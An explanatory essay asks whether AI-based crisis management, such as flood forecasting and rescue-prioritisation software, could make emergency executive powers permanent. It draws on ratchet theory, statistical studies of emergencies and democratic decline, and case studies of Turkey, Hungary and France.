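# Does AI-enabled crisis management make emergency executive power permanent?

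## Emergency powers, ratchets and AI decision support: the basic ideas

Emergency powers are legal authority that the executive may use only during a declared or recognised crisis. The executive means the president or prime minister, the ministers and the agencies they direct. Emergency powers let a government do things that the law normally forbids, such as searching homes without a warrant or ruling by decree. Most countries write such powers into their constitutions, and most have used them.

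Emergency powers should end with the crisis, but sometimes they outlast it or leave substantial changes behind after they end. Scholars have long argued about how often this happens. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence to forecast disasters and plan the response, and a newer worry is that this software might enlarge the powers the executive takes in a crisis or make them harder to take back. Research on emergency powers covers many countries and several decades, but research on AI in crises mostly measures how fast and accurate the systems are and rarely examines how they affect the powers of government.

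### How a state of emergency works

A state of emergency is the formal legal condition that activates emergency powers. The Roman Republic had a version of it. In 1795, France became the first modern nation state to include one in its constitution, and Spain and Latin America followed the French model. Today about 90 percent of constitutions contain emergency provisions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of *State of Emergency*, a book by researchers at the universities of Hamburg and Aarhus. The researchers counted at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. At the beginning of May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 99 countries were under a state of emergency.

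The usual justification for emergency powers is speed. Parliamentary debate and court review take time that a government may not have when a river is rising. Emergency provisions shorten the reaction time and give the government room for manoeuvre. The Hamburg and Aarhus researchers point out that these provisions are also paradoxical, because they suspend part of the constitutional order so as to restore it. Emergency powers make sense only where a ruler's power is limited. An absolute monarch has no use for them, since he already holds every power they could give him.

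The rules for declaring an emergency specify the permitted grounds and who decides. In 2017, 49 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions listed war or aggression as a ground, and 39 percent listed internal security. National disasters, such as floods and earthquakes, appeared in 38 percent, up from 7 percent in 1950. 81 percent of these constitutions allowed the head of state to declare an emergency, but only 56 percent required approval from another body, most often a chamber of the legislature.

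During a state of emergency, 69 percent of constitutions let the government suspend some basic rights. Many also let it censor the press or use soldiers inside the country. Only 15 percent expressly forbid dissolving the legislature during that time.

The most useful way to compare constitutions is by how they end an emergency. In Republican Rome, an emergency expired automatically after six months. Lawyers now call such a provision a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. Every sunset clause relies on a default rule, which determines whether a power expires or continues if nobody acts. By 2017, about 36 percent of constitutions set a time limit on emergencies and required the legislature to approve any extension, up from 19 percent in 1979. Without a time limit, an emergency lasts until somebody with the authority ends it, and that may be the same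 executive that holds the emergency powers.

All these figures describe constitutional texts, so they leave out emergency powers conferred by ordinary statutes and how governments behave in practice. The researchers also combined the main provisions into an index from 0 (tight limits on the executive) to 1 (no effective limits), and democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. One explanation they offer is that autocratic governments can overstep the text without political consequences. We therefore cannot tell much from a constitution's emergency clauses alone about how a government will use them.

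At worst, an emergency can provide an opportunity for autocratization, political scientists' term for a decline in the democratic qualities of a political system. In 1930 a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president. Trujillo used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, and his autocratic rule lasted for decades. Emergency powers can also outlast a crisis in countries that stay democratic, though the process is less dramatic.

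### The ratchet

A mechanical ratchet lets a wheel turn in only one direction. In the study of government, a ratchet is a pattern in which power grows during a crisis and afterwards falls only part of the way back. The best-known version of the idea is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history by the American economic historian Robert Higgs of how the US government grew through wars and depressions. Higgs restated it more plainly in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009).

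Higgs divides each episode into five phases. In the first, pre-crisis normality, government grows slowly because organised opponents can block or weaken most significant proposals. The second phase, expansion, begins when a crisis breaks out. The public demands that the government do something, without much idea of what, and plans that had stalled for years suddenly pass. Higgs cites the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which he describes as mostly a collection of provisions the Department of Justice had long wanted. In the third phase, maturity, officials run the new programmes and defend their budgets, and the public gets used to them. Retrenchment follows once the danger fades and people tire of the burdens. In the last phase, a new normality, slow growth resumes from a higher starting point.

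US military spending rose from about 1 percent of GDP in fiscal year 1940 to more than 40 percent at the peak of the Second World War. Nobody disputes that there was extensive rollback, meaning the removal of crisis powers or systems after the crisis, once the war ended. Higgs's claim is about what remained. He counts it as a ratchet only if government ends up larger than it was before the crisis and larger than it would have become by then at its old rate of growth.

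Higgs's curve is a schematic drawing, and its vertical axis combines the size, scope and power of government, a composite for which no official statistic exists. Higgs openly opposes big government and calls the people who drive the process "opportunists" throughout. Other scholars dispute how common the pattern is and what causes it. The curve's shape is still useful to readers who share none of his politics, because it shows which quantities to compare.

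### How much of the surge stays

A simple measure follows from the shape:

share retained = (level after − level before) / (peak − level before)

In a hypothetical country, the executive holds 10 special powers before a crisis, 50 at the peak and 18 afterwards. The crisis added 40 powers and 8 of them remain, so the share retained is 8/40, or 20 percent. Zero would mean complete rollback, and 100 percent would mean the executive kept every added power.

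The measure is flawed because it counts every change in the meantime as an effect of the crisis. Suppose the executive had been gaining powers slowly for years and would have reached 14 by the later date anyway. Then the crisis explains only 4 of the 8 extra powers, and the part of the surge that survived because of the crisis is nearer 10 percent than 20. The economist Tyler Cowen makes this kind of objection to Higgs in a passage that Econlib (2014) quotes. He points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Nobody can observe the trend that would have continued without the crisis, so researchers have to estimate it, and much of the debate about ratchets is about that estimate.

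Counting powers is also harder than the example suggests. A raw count treats a power to detain people without trial the same as a power to skip the usual bidding rules for sandbags, though the first matters more. The Hamburg and Aarhus researchers had the same problem with their index, and they weighted its six components equally because they knew of no broadly accepted theory of which mattered most. The date of the second measurement also matters, since a country can look very different one year and ten years after a crisis.

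### Three kinds of residue

Residue is what a crisis leaves behind. Legal residue consists of the powers that governments keep through emergency statutes that stay in force and court rulings that later judges treat as precedents. Institutional residue consists of offices, budgets and habits. During the First World War, for example, the US government set up the Emergency Fleet Corporation to build merchant ships that would carry supplies to Europe. The agency kept building ships after the armistice, and under a 1920 law it became a government-owned shipping line. Higgs attaches most weight to habits, particularly the public's having grown used to a more active government.

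Technical residue consists of data, models and software. Higgs does not list it separately among the things that remain after a crisis, understandably, since his main cases date from the first half of the twentieth century. It needs its own category because it can remain when the other two do not. Suppose a legislature lets officials collect mobile phone locations during a flood to find stranded people. The law expires after ninety days and the temporary office closes, but the location records may still be on a server, along with a model that engineers trained on them. If the police later use the records to investigate burglaries, that is function creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one it was built for.

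Each kind of residue also has to be rolled back differently. Legislators can repeal a statute or let it lapse, and a finance ministry can cut a budget. Removing technical residue requires someone to find the copies, delete the data and decide what to do with models trained on it. Because a country may give back nearly every legal power while keeping nearly all of the data, a single figure for the share retained can be misleading.

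### From a river gauge to a recommendation

AI decision support is software that uses AI to detect events, make forecasts, rank options or assign resources for officials who still formally make the decisions. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) describes uses at every stage of decision-making in floods and droughts, from gathering data to using language models to moderate meetings between parties who disagree.

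The chain starts with measurements. *Decision-focused Sensing and Forecasting for Adaptive and Rapid Flood Response* (2025) lists rainfall, soil moisture and ground elevation among the usual inputs, and notes that satellite data cover wide areas but often lack detail and arrive infrequently. A forecasting model turns the measurements into a prediction. *AIFL* (2026), a model from the European weather centre ECMWF, predicts the flow of whole rivers over the coming days. Dublin City Council is piloting a citywide system that could give 13 to 21 hours' warning of a flood, as Costa (2026) reports in *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin*. Its developers used a decade of the council's data, according to The Irish Times' *‘The most valuable thing we can give people is time’* (2026).

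Officials then need to know which streets will flood. A Chinese model called GAST combines rain forecasts with data on terrain and drains to estimate the depth and speed of the water. It can finish a simulation with more than 3 million computational units within 30 seconds. A district of Ningbo used it for rolling three-hour forecasts during Typhoon Muifa in 2022, and the predicted maximum depths were off by 13 percent on average. These figures come from *Climate Gambit* (Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times that relies heavily on the model's developers.

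The step from forecast to recommendation is where the software starts to bear on who gets help. Schneider, Halekotte and colleagues (2025), in *A Method for Rapid Area Prioritisation in Flood Disaster Response*, worked it through for Cologne, using a simulated 500-year flood. They divided the city into 3,740 hexagonal tiles, each about 420 metres across. For every tile the system checks how many buildings are under water, whether a flooded care facility is there, how much dry ground lies close by and whether a road still leads out. A Bayesian network, a model that links such facts through tables of probabilities, then estimates the chance that the risk of people needing assistance is high, medium, low or absent. The system turns the four chances into one score:

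score = 1 × P(high) + 0.66 × P(medium) + 0.33 × P(low)

A tile scores about 0.76 if it has a 50 percent chance of high risk, 30 percent of medium and 20 percent of low. The software groups tiles with similar scores. In the Cologne exercise, it marked 202 tiles as "high priority", 536 as "priority" and 333 as exposed but less urgent. Responders would get a coloured map and decide where to send the boats.

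Part of the decision has already been made by then, because someone chose the weights and decided that a flooded care facility puts its tile straight into the highest risk state. Schneider and colleagues want people to settle these matters before the flood, when there is time to consult experts, but they leave the weights adjustable during the response. The method has been tested only on a simulated flood, so it is too early to call it sensible engineering, but the reasoning is clear enough. People can argue about priorities better before an emergency than during one.

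Who sits in that office matters politically, though. Centralization is a shift of information or decisions from local, legislative or independent bodies to the top of the executive. A national ministry that sets the weights for every city has more say over local rescues than one that lets the fire brigades set them. Only evidence can settle whether AI decision support moves decisions upward in practice, and the systems in Dublin and Ningbo serve local authorities.

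Software may also reduce the number of people between an order and its execution. Bureaucratic friction is the delay, dissent and refusal that arise because orders pass through many people. This friction can lead to deaths in a flood, but it can also protect people from a government that abuses its emergency powers.

None of this software confers legal authority. A city can forecast a flood and rank its districts without declaring an emergency. But an official who uses these results to order people out of their homes, for instance, needs the legal power to do so.

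### Two questions about AI

The question of whether AI-enabled crisis management makes emergency power permanent has two parts. The first is whether AI increases the power that the executive gains in a crisis, and the second is whether it increases the share of that power that the executive keeps afterward.

The surge in powers and the share retained need separate answers because an increase in either leaves more power in place. Leaving the earlier trend aside, the power that remains equals the surge multiplied by the share retained. In the invented country, that was 40 × 20 percent, or 8 powers. If AI doubled either the surge or the share alone, 16 would remain. If it doubled both, 32 would remain. Stricter rules for declaring an emergency would help with a larger surge, whereas expiry dates and deletion duties bear on the share.

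*State of Emergency* finds that countries take longer to return to their earlier condition when a declaration gives the executive more additional power. If AI adds to that power, this alone could slow the return. However, the finding concerns constitutional powers, and the paper does not study AI.

The answer to either question could also be no. A map that singles out 202 tiles might let a mayor evacuate a few neighbourhoods instead of half the city, which takes less coercion, and a reliable forecast might show sooner that the danger has passed. The share kept depends heavily on the default rule, since an emergency decree with a sunset clause lapses unless someone renews it, while a database remains until someone deletes it.

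## How often emergency rule is followed by lasting executive gains

Democracies under a state of emergency are more likely to decline than other democracies, but it is much less clear how often the emergency causes the decline. None of the research on this question covers AI. Most of it measures democratic decline, which overlaps only partly with the power an executive keeps. For example, a government can keep a wartime wiretapping law for decades while elections and courts carry on as before, and its score on a democracy index would hardly change.

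### Sixty democracies, 1974 to 2016

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney ran the first statistical test. Their 2019 paper, *When Democracy has a Fever*, used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The later version, *Autocratization by Decree* (Comparative Politics, 2021), reports a figure of 75 percent.

Lührmann and Rooney tested whether democracies declined more often during declared emergencies than outside them, as they describe in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured decline using data from V-Dem, the Varieties of Democracy Institute in Gothenburg, which collects ratings of democratic institutions from more than 3,000 country experts. The ratings show 54 cases over about four decades in which a democracy eroded substantially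 or broke down. Lührmann and Rooney combined these with records of declared emergencies. They adjusted for other factors that affect democracies, such as economic development and inequality, so that their estimate does not simply reflect poor or unequal countries having more emergencies.

"75 percent more likely" is a relative increase, not a 75 percent chance. If 4 in 100 democracies would have started to erode without an emergency, the estimate implies that 7 in 100 would during one. The 2019 figure implies a little over 6.

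Both versions cover the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate probably shifted by 16 points because Lührmann and Rooney changed how they coded or modelled the data. The direction of the result looks fairly solid, but its exact size is sensitive to such choices and therefore not very reliable.

They also report that when a serious decline coincided with a state of emergency, the democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases. But most declining democracies collapse, whether or not there is an emergency. *How democracies prevail* (2021), which covers the period since 1900, finds that only about one in five avoids breakdown once a decline has begun, which puts the overall collapse rate at around 80 percent. The two figures come from different samples, and the 80 percent includes some of the emergency cases, so the gap between them is weak evidence that emergencies make collapse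 more likely. If emergencies do harm, they seem to do so more by starting or speeding up a decline than by making it end in collapse.

### Does the emergency do the damage?

Leaders who mean to dismantle democracy have more reason than others to declare emergencies. This alone could produce the whole correlation.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 democracies have leaders who want to dismantle democracy. Half of these leaders declare an emergency, and democracy erodes in half of their countries, with or without a declaration. Of the other 80 leaders, a quarter declare an emergency, and democracy erodes in 5 percent of their countries, again with or without a declaration. Democracy then erodes in 6 of the 30 countries under an emergency (20 percent) and 8 of the 70 others (about 11 percent). Erosion is therefore 75 percent more likely under an emergency, the same as the published estimate, even though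 emergencies have no effect in this example.

Controlling for development and inequality cannot rule this problem out, because neither measures a leader's intentions. That does not make Lührmann and Rooney's result spurious, and they interpret it cautiously. They compare a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a sick democracy and may also make it sicker.

Rooney's earlier dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, draws on 147 national constitutions and more than 500 amendments, and argues that generous emergency powers give leaders an incentive to invite crises so that they can use them. If that is right, the powers help cause some of the crises that seem to justify them, and limits on declaring an emergency would matter more than limits on its length.

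A crisis such as a coup attempt or an insurgency can also wreck a democracy without a declaration of emergency. To separate the effect of the crisis from that of the declaration, a researcher would want to compare countries that went through similar crises, only some of which declared an emergency.

There are still good reasons to think that emergencies contribute to lasting executive gains. Declaring an emergency gives a leader new powers and a justification for them, through a procedure that looks legal. Lührmann and Rooney add that the damage can survive a change of government, since a new leader who is still securing control has less incentive to restore the old limits. This last point comes closest to describing a ratchet, because it explains why executive power might stay high after the leader who seized it has gone.

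### Natural disasters and man-made crises

In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, the political scientist Patrick Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. He found no link between emergencies over natural disasters and democratic decline, but emergencies over man-made events inside the country were associated with decline.

Declarations after natural disasters depend much less on what the leader wants, because leaders cannot control when disasters happen. If declaring an emergency caused the damage by itself, some of it should also appear after these declarations, but Peltz does not find it. The finding fits the view that leaders' intentions, or the crisis itself, account for much of the overall correlation.

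It also fits another explanation, that disaster emergencies give governments narrower powers and nobody to blame. A government can more easily use a riot than a flood as a reason to arrest its opponents. Trujillo exploited a hurricane in 1930, but the Dominican Republic was not a consolidated democracy.

This distinction is somewhat reassuring for AI, because the systems for Dublin, Ningbo and Cologne deal with floods, and Peltz finds no link between that kind of emergency and decline. Software that helps a government respond to unrest or terrorism would be more worrying.

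Peltz also found that abuse is less likely in democracies where the high court is independent, opposition parties can oversee and investigate the government, and the emergency provisions are well designed. The same problem of interpretation applies here, since countries with strong courts may also be less likely to elect leaders who want to abuse an emergency. Even so, the effect of a declaration clearly varies between countries.

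### Five democracies that declined

Case studies are better suited to showing how an emergency turns into lasting power, which statistics of this kind cannot do. In *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, a report for the Israel Democracy Institute, Dagan and Benvenisty (2026) compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey and concluded that emergencies played an important part in weakening or ending democracy in these countries.

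A broad definition of emergencies includes formal emergency powers, extraordinary powers that work the same way under another name, and rhetoric that presents ordinary political aims as urgent. In Venezuela, for example, a 2000 law let President Hugo Chávez legislate on his own, and he issued 49 decrees under it. The law was not formally an emergency law, but the government justified it by citing urgency.

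The five cases in the comparison cannot show how often emergencies lead to decline, because none is a stable democracy that went through an emergency and recovered. To qualify, a country needed at least 15 years as a reasonably sound democracy on V-Dem's scale, followed by a decline. Dagan and Benvenisty left out the Philippines because its democracy had been too unstable. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down.

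What the report does offer is the order of events:

| Country | Start of the decline | When formal emergency powers came in | V-Dem category in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2013 at the earliest | About a decade later | Electoral democracy |
| India | 2014 | After other institutions had weakened | Electoral autocracy |
| Hungary | 2010 | After it no longer counted as a democracy | Electoral autocracy |
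| Venezuela | 1999 | Almost from the start | Electoral autocracy |
| Turkey | 2002 at the earliest | After it no longer counted as a democracy | Electoral autocracy |

An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that fall short of being free and fair. Emergency measures came near the beginning of the decline only in Venezuela. In the other four countries, the decline was well under way before the government turned to formal emergency powers, though leaders often used the language of emergency earlier. On this evidence, formal emergencies mostly sped up or entrenched a decline that had other origins. This fits the fever comparison and makes it harder to interpret the 75 percent as a causal effect.

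India had earlier rolled back an emergency expansion of executive power. During the emergency of the mid-1970s, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government had the constitution amended to limit court review of emergency declarations. V-Dem does not classify India as a democracy for 1975 to 1977. The country reversed the amendment about two years later, and it was a democracy again for more than three decades before the decline that put it in the study. A researcher studying India in 1976 would have recorded a large executive gain, most of which did not last.

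### Turkey, 2016 to 2018

Turkey is the clearest of the five cases in which emergency powers became ordinary ones. By 2016, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party, in power since 2002, had purged the army's leadership, brought most of the press under its control and changed the rules for appointing judges. V-Dem has classified Turkey as an electoral autocracy since 2014.

On 20 July 2016, after a failed military coup, Turkey's government declared a state of emergency. It said it needed the powers to fight the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher whose movement had been its ally until they fell out in 2013. The government extended the emergency seven times, by three months each time, so it lasted two years.

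During those two years the government issued 37 emergency decrees without parliamentary oversight. Most of their provisions had nothing to do with the coup, according to Dagan and Benvenisty. The decrees covered social insurance, education and health, and changed the structure of the public administration. The authorities detained about 150,000 people and dismissed about 130,000 public employees. Good Authority puts the dismissals at more than 140,000 and adds that the government shut down 1,500 civil groups. The government also closed 15 universities, dismissed more than 6,000 academics and abolished elections for university rectors.

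Emergency powers can move authority from local to central government. A Turkish decree of September 2016 let the interior ministry remove elected local officials accused of a crime, without waiting for a conviction, and appoint their replacements. The government used it to replace 94 of 102 Kurdish mayors.

In 2017, with the emergency still in force and political activity heavily restricted, Turkish voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that replaced the parliamentary system with a presidential one. The amendments allowed the president to issue decrees equivalent to ordinary legislation, appoint ministers without a confidence vote in parliament, dissolve parliament and declare emergencies. Erdoğan won the 2018 presidential election, and the emergency expired on 19 July that year.

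When Turkey's state of emergency lapsed, almost none of the emergency powers formally remained in force. But the most important one, the power to rule by decree, had moved into the permanent constitution. Between July 2018 and October 2022 the president issued 109 decrees and 6,089 presidential decisions. When Covid-19 arrived, the government relied on health legislation and decrees that it did not label as emergency measures, so a count of emergency declarations would miss most of what it did. Dagan and Benvenisty conclude that Erdoğan let the emergency lapse because he no longer had much use for it.

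The emergency probably brought the new constitution forward, and it quite possibly decided the vote, which was close, because it allowed the government to silence much of the opposing side. But the ruling party already controlled most of the institutions that might have stopped it, and it might eventually have obtained the new constitution without the emergency.

When severe earthquakes later struck, the government declared another emergency, which also restricted rights. Dagan and Benvenisty see no clear connection between that emergency and the consolidation of autocracy. This supports Peltz's distinction, but only weakly, because by then there was less left to consolidate.

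### What Covid-19 added

The pandemic was a fairer test than usual because governments everywhere faced the same disease at about the same time, and no leader had brought it on to gain power. The political scientist Magnus Lundgren and colleagues at Stockholm University surveyed 180 countries from January to June 2020. Lundgren told the science news service idw that there were about as many states of emergency in those six months as from 2010 to 2019. The influence of neighbouring countries helped explain which governments declared one, so leaders' ambitions were not the only factor.

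In V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) rated 48 countries in April 2020 as being at high risk of democratic decline, 34 at medium risk and 47 at low risk. They checked each government's response to the pandemic for nine kinds of violation, such as expanding executive power without a time limit or oversight, restricting the media, and sidelining the legislature. A single severe violation was enough for a high-risk rating.

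They also moved a country up one level if its democracy had already declined substantially over the previous ten years. That is sensible for a warning system, but the ratings cannot be used as evidence that emergencies are more dangerous in declining democracies, because they were built on that assumption.

In July 2020 the V-Dem Institute judged the risk of democratic backsliding highest in El Salvador, Hungary, India, the Philippines, Serbia, Sri Lanka and Uganda, where governments might be using the pandemic to erode already weak institutions. By December, governments' new measures seemed to respect democratic standards better than those of the first wave, according to the institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* brief that month.

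The fullest count is the V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* brief, which covers 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. It found that 131 governments, or 91 percent, broke at least one democratic standard. Twelve of the 13 governments with no violations were democracies with high or upper-middle incomes, and the other was Bolivia.

The 91 percent reflects each country's worst moment, which is the peak of the surge in the ratchet model, so it does not measure lasting gains. By June 2021, some countries' scores had improved, while others had stayed the same or worsened. According to the notes to the V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* dashboard, the pandemic scores are not estimates of how democratic a country is. Researchers could use V-Dem's yearly democracy ratings to estimate how much of the surge stayed, but there appears to be no published count of how many of the 144 countries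 returned to their earlier level.

*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a paper in the NYU Journal of Law & Liberty, claims to have found a ratchet effect in US state regulation. It found that regulatory restrictions in the states grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021. Most of the increase came from states that lean Democratic, and differences in population or household income do not explain the pattern.

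The growth is small. A state with 100,000 restrictions in 2019 would have had about 101,130 two years later. More importantly, the pandemic was not over in 2021, so these figures cover only the rise. The data start in 2018, leaving very little earlier history for estimating what the states would have done without Covid-19. A count of restrictions also measures how much the state regulates people and businesses, not what the executive may do without the legislature. The study is good evidence that regulation grew faster during the pandemic, but weak evidence that the increase was permanent.

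### The share nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have measured what share of emergencies leaves the executive with a lasting gain in power. Lührmann and Rooney's estimate compares risks, so it cannot be converted into such a share without knowing how many emergencies there were and what followed each one. A proper count would need to determine what share of the added powers the executive kept after each emergency. It would also need to include powers kept through ordinary laws and constitutional amendments, or it would wrongly count Turkey as a case where the executive gave them up.

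Serious democratic erosion, the worst outcome, probably did not follow most emergencies in democracies. V-Dem's ratings show 54 cases of such erosion in about four decades, while at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. Some countries did so repeatedly. Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo declared four emergencies as president of the Philippines. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods and the count of emergencies includes autocracies.

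It isn't possible to estimate, even roughly, how often emergency rule is followed by smaller gains, such as a statute that stays in force or an agency that outlives its purpose. They could follow few emergencies or nearly all of them.

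## How a temporary power becomes permanent, and the case that it usually does not

Nobody has measured how often executives keep their emergency powers, but there is good evidence about how they have done it in particular countries. Emergency powers become permanent in five main ways. A legislature can copy an emergency rule into ordinary law. People who benefit from a new office or subsidy can defend it. Courts can treat what they tolerated in a crisis as a precedent. The public can get used to the powers. A new crisis can begin before the old powers end and justify keeping them.

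Hungary is the most useful recent case because its government ruled by decree for most of six years and then stopped in May 2026, so we can check what remained. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that such cases show a ratchet, and their objections are the best test of the five routes. All the evidence here is about emergency powers, and none of it involves AI.

### Hungary's two emergencies

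In spring 2020 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" in Hungary over Covid-19. This is a state of emergency in the usual sense, although Hungarian law reserves that name for a different regime. It allows the government to suspend laws, depart from them and take other extraordinary measures, as Telex's *They announced the end of the special legal order five years ago* (2025) explains.

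At the time, Hungary's constitution made emergency decrees lapse after fifteen days unless parliament agreed to extend them. Parliament, which Orbán's party controlled, agreed in advance. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023), a human rights organisation, describes the result as carte blanche to override any Act of Parliament by decree.

The minister Gergely Gulyás promised in 2020 that the special regime would end "sooner than in most European countries". It stopped for a few months. But on 24 May 2022 Orbán declared a state of danger over the war in Ukraine, according to D&T's *War-Related State of Emergency Ends After 4 Years* (2026). A new declaration followed on 1 November 2022, when new constitutional rules on emergencies came into force. Parliament then authorised repeated extensions, the last in autumn 2025.

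Hungary's government had much the same general power to legislate by decree during the pandemic and during a foreign war, although the two emergencies call for quite different measures. Mészáros (2024), in *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary*, argues that the government was using emergencies to expand its political power. The number and content of the decrees give this some support. Horváth (2025) counted more than 1,000 emergency decrees since March 2020, which departed from over 200 pieces of legislation. More than a hundred had no discernible connection to the pandemic or the war.

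By that count, roughly nine in ten decrees had some connection to one of the crises, so the emergency was not wholly a pretext. The other tenth shows that nothing effectively confined the power to its stated purpose. Some of the measures restricted rights. Telex mentions a pandemic-era rule against fearmongering that led to an arrest over a five-word Facebook post. As late as February 2026, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) warned that the executive could take disputes away from the courts altogether.

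### What survived in Hungary

After the opposition Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026, its leader, Péter Magyar, asked the outgoing government to extend Hungary's emergency to 31 May. Emergency decrees lapse when the emergency does, and Tisza estimated that about 160 were still in force. Magyar wanted his government to have time to amend the affected laws. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* reports that the outgoing government declined.

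The new parliament therefore passed Act XIV of 2026 at its first sitting, on 9 May. Parliament bypassed its standard rules to vote that day, and the result was 190 to 6, according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). The Act took effect on 14 May, as the emergency lapsed.

Only about 160 of more than 1,000 decrees, roughly 15 percent, were still in force when the emergency ended, though parliament may have replaced some of the others with statutes. Daily News Hungary reports that the government issued just over 170 decrees under the war emergency, but that figure is so close to the number in force at the end that it probably excludes decrees that had already lapsed.

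Act XIV kept only some of the 160 decrees. For example, Deloitte's *Emergency decrees* (2026) notes that the Act did not cover a simplified procedure for reporting local business tax advances. The government's official explanation of the Act, in *Indokolások Tára* (2026), a supplement to the official gazette Magyar Közlöny, identifies 12 converted decrees by number, about 8 percent of the 160. It also describes other converted rules, such as those on the fuel price, without giving a decree number. In total it covers about 30 subjects. If each came from one decree, the share would be nearer 20 percent, but this is a rough guess, because some subjects may draw on several decrees and a few may not come from an emergency decree at all.

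Most of the measures that survived are economic. The Act keeps a cap on fuel prices, limits on the profit margins of food shops and drugstores, and tax breaks for restaurants. It requires energy companies to store another 800 million cubic metres of gas and protects rural cash machines from closure. It also exempts business gifts of pálinka, a fruit brandy, from income tax if the giver buys the bottle directly from the tax warehouse.

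A few of the rules involve coercion:

- Police can close a shop for up to three months if they have opened criminal proceedings over drug dealing on the premises, unless the owner's own report led to the case.
- Authorities can order people and companies to help fight plant diseases, a power that the previous government extended by decree because of an infection in vineyards.
- The prison service now runs the country's reformatories for young offenders, which used to come under the minister for child protection. A commander from the prison service heads each one. Police supervise the reformatories continuously and must give residents a chance to report abuse without staff present.

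The reformatory rules are the most serious of these, because they put children in state custody under a different kind of authority. Nothing described in the official explanation restricts speech or assembly.

Some of the converted rules have end dates. Under the Act (Magyar Közlöny, 2026), a pause on loan payments for farmers hit by frost or drought runs until 30 November 2026, and one for farmers hit by foot-and-mouth disease runs until 30 June 2027. But Deloitte points out that the Act generally sets no time limit on the converted rules, and that some could become permanent.

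A rule can survive an emergency, though, without the executive keeping the power that made it. The Hungarian government's biggest gain from the emergency was the power to override statutes by decree, which ended on 14 May. It now needs parliament to change the shop-closure rules. DLA Piper's *Regulatory Updates from Hungary* (2026) similarly describes the change as a return to the normal hierarchy of legal sources. In Turkey, by contrast, rule by decree had already moved into the constitution by the time the state of emergency ended in 2018.

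Hungary's older emergency, a "state of crisis caused by mass migration", has been in force since 2016. It allows the authorities to push asylum seekers back across the border fence without an individual procedure. It was due to expire on 7 September 2026, but Magyar's government extended it to 31 December, saying it needed time to negotiate replacement legislation with the European Union. Human Rights Watch objects that the conditions that could justify the emergency are absent and that parliament can pass new rules in the ordinary way.

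That objection seems right, because the government's reason for the extension had more to do with negotiations in Brussels than with arrivals at the border. The same government ended rule by decree but found it convenient to keep an emergency that mostly burdens people who cannot vote in Hungary.

### France's 2017 law

France was under a state of emergency for almost two years after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Just before it ended, parliament passed the law of 30 October 2017 on internal security and terrorism, which put milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

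During the emergency, the interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to twelve hours a day. Under the 2017 law, the minister can forbid a person to leave an area no smaller than a municipality and make them report to the police once a day. The law requires a judge to authorise home searches, which officials could carry out without a judge's permission during the emergency. It also lets officials close places of worship and set up security zones around events. Officials can use these powers only to prevent terrorism, while the emergency powers also covered other threats to public order. Parliament first adopted the main measures for a trial period and made them permanent in 2021.

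The French case closely fits the definition of a ratchet, because the executive still has authority over individuals that it lacked in ordinary times before 2015. Most of the emergency rules that Hungary converted into ordinary law regulate prices, taxes and loans. France converted far fewer, but they include powers to restrict a suspect's movements without a criminal conviction.

*Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, counts France among the countries that failed to leave emergency rule properly and offers Germany as a partial counterexample. Germany's constitution provides for four separate emergencies, each with explicit conditions and a formal vote in the legislature. Similar provisions probably would not have changed much in France, because the French powers survived through an ordinary statute passed by parliament. Rules about declaring and ending emergencies do not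 stop a parliament from passing one.

### Beneficiaries, precedents and habits

Levinson and Sachs (2015) point out in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* that politicians can entrench a policy without making it formally hard to repeal. A subsidy, for instance, creates beneficiaries who will campaign to keep it.

Hungary's mortgage rules, for example, hold the reference rates on many home loans at their level of 27 October 2021. The freeze began at the start of 2022, before the invasion of Ukraine, and has outlasted both the pandemic emergency and the war emergency. Borrowers can work out what ending the freeze would cost them, while the costs to banks are much harder for voters to see. A new government therefore has little to gain by letting such a rule lapse in its first week.

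Public bodies can be beneficiaries too. The Emergency Fleet Corporation outlasted the First World War by well over a decade, and Hungary's prison service now has a statutory role in the reformatories. Powers such as house searches have no large group of recipients who are grateful for them, so the police and ministries that use them are more likely to defend them.

There is less evidence about precedent. Bradley (2013) describes the worry that courts that defer to the government in an emergency may create precedents that distort the law in normal times. A court can also set a precedent against the government by striking down what it did. Often there is no ruling. In June 2026, Hungary's Constitutional Court terminated its review of a February 2026 decree that a judge had asked it to find unconstitutional (Hungarian Constitutional Court, *III/986/2026*, 2026). The case therefore set no precedent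 that could support or restrain a later government.

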